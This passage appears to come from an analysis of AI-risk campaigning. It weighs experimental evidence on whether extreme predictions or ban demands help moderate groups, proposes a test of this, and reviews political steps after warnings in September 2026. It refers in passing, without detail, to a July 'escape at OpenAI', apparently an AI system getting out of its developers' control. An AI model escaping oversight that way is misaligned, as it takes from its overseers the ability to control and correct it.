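That difference matters for AI because a prediction of extinction and a call for a ban are extreme in content, not in tactics. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that blunter messages would benefit moderate campaigners. They also don't justify violence or sabotage, which harm people and can damage the cause. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020) that extreme protest actions reduced public support for the movements behind them. The two findings are compatible because extreme tactics can reduce support for the group that uses them while increasing support for a more moderate group.

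Animal rights and climate change are also familiar causes with well-known moderate groups. Many people couldn't name an organisation that campaigns on AI, so they may not distinguish moderate groups from radical ones.

The petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues doesn't settle the matter for AI, because everyone saw all three petitions and no group read about a radical campaign alongside a moderate one. Among people willing to sign something, the pessimistic statement did not make the balanced petition more popular. This result doesn't support the idea that a gloomy message pushes people towards a compromise, but the statement was about jobs and was hardly radical.

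An experiment could directly test whether an extreme demand or an extreme prediction increases support for a proposal for compulsory safety tests, reduces it or makes no difference. All participants would judge the same proposal. One group would read only the proposal, another would first read a call to ban superintelligence, and a third would first read a prediction of extinction with no policy attached.

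### What followed the September 2026 warnings

Several political steps came soon after the warnings. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for companies to slow improvements in AI capabilities. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's first commitment, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also endorsed the idea. On 23 September Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, formally unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development, with penalties modelled on those for illegal work on nuclear weapons. Later that month President Trump met AI executives at the White House. In November Andy Burnham called for international agreement on human control of AI.

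Some of this was under way before the warnings, so they cannot account for all of it. SmarterArticles notes that Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. In July, more than 1,200 people at AI companies had asked the government to prepare for a possible slowdown, under the title "Pacing the Frontier", which the title of Amodei's essay closely resembles. Trump also said that month, after the escape at OpenAI, that he was looking at controls.

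The warnings may still have changed the timing of these steps or the attention they received. Better evidence of an effect would include changes to the bill between its announcement and its unveiling, new supporters who named the warnings as their reason, or records of what companies had planned before 8 September. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the July escape, because several of the people who gave them were also reacting to the escape.

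The warnings could also have influenced politicians and company heads directly, since they read the same posts as everyone else. The October polls make this more plausible, because hardly any voters named AI as the country's most important problem. But politicians could also see that most people were concerned about AI and that many voters were angry about data centres, so they may have expected voters to support action even before they demanded it.
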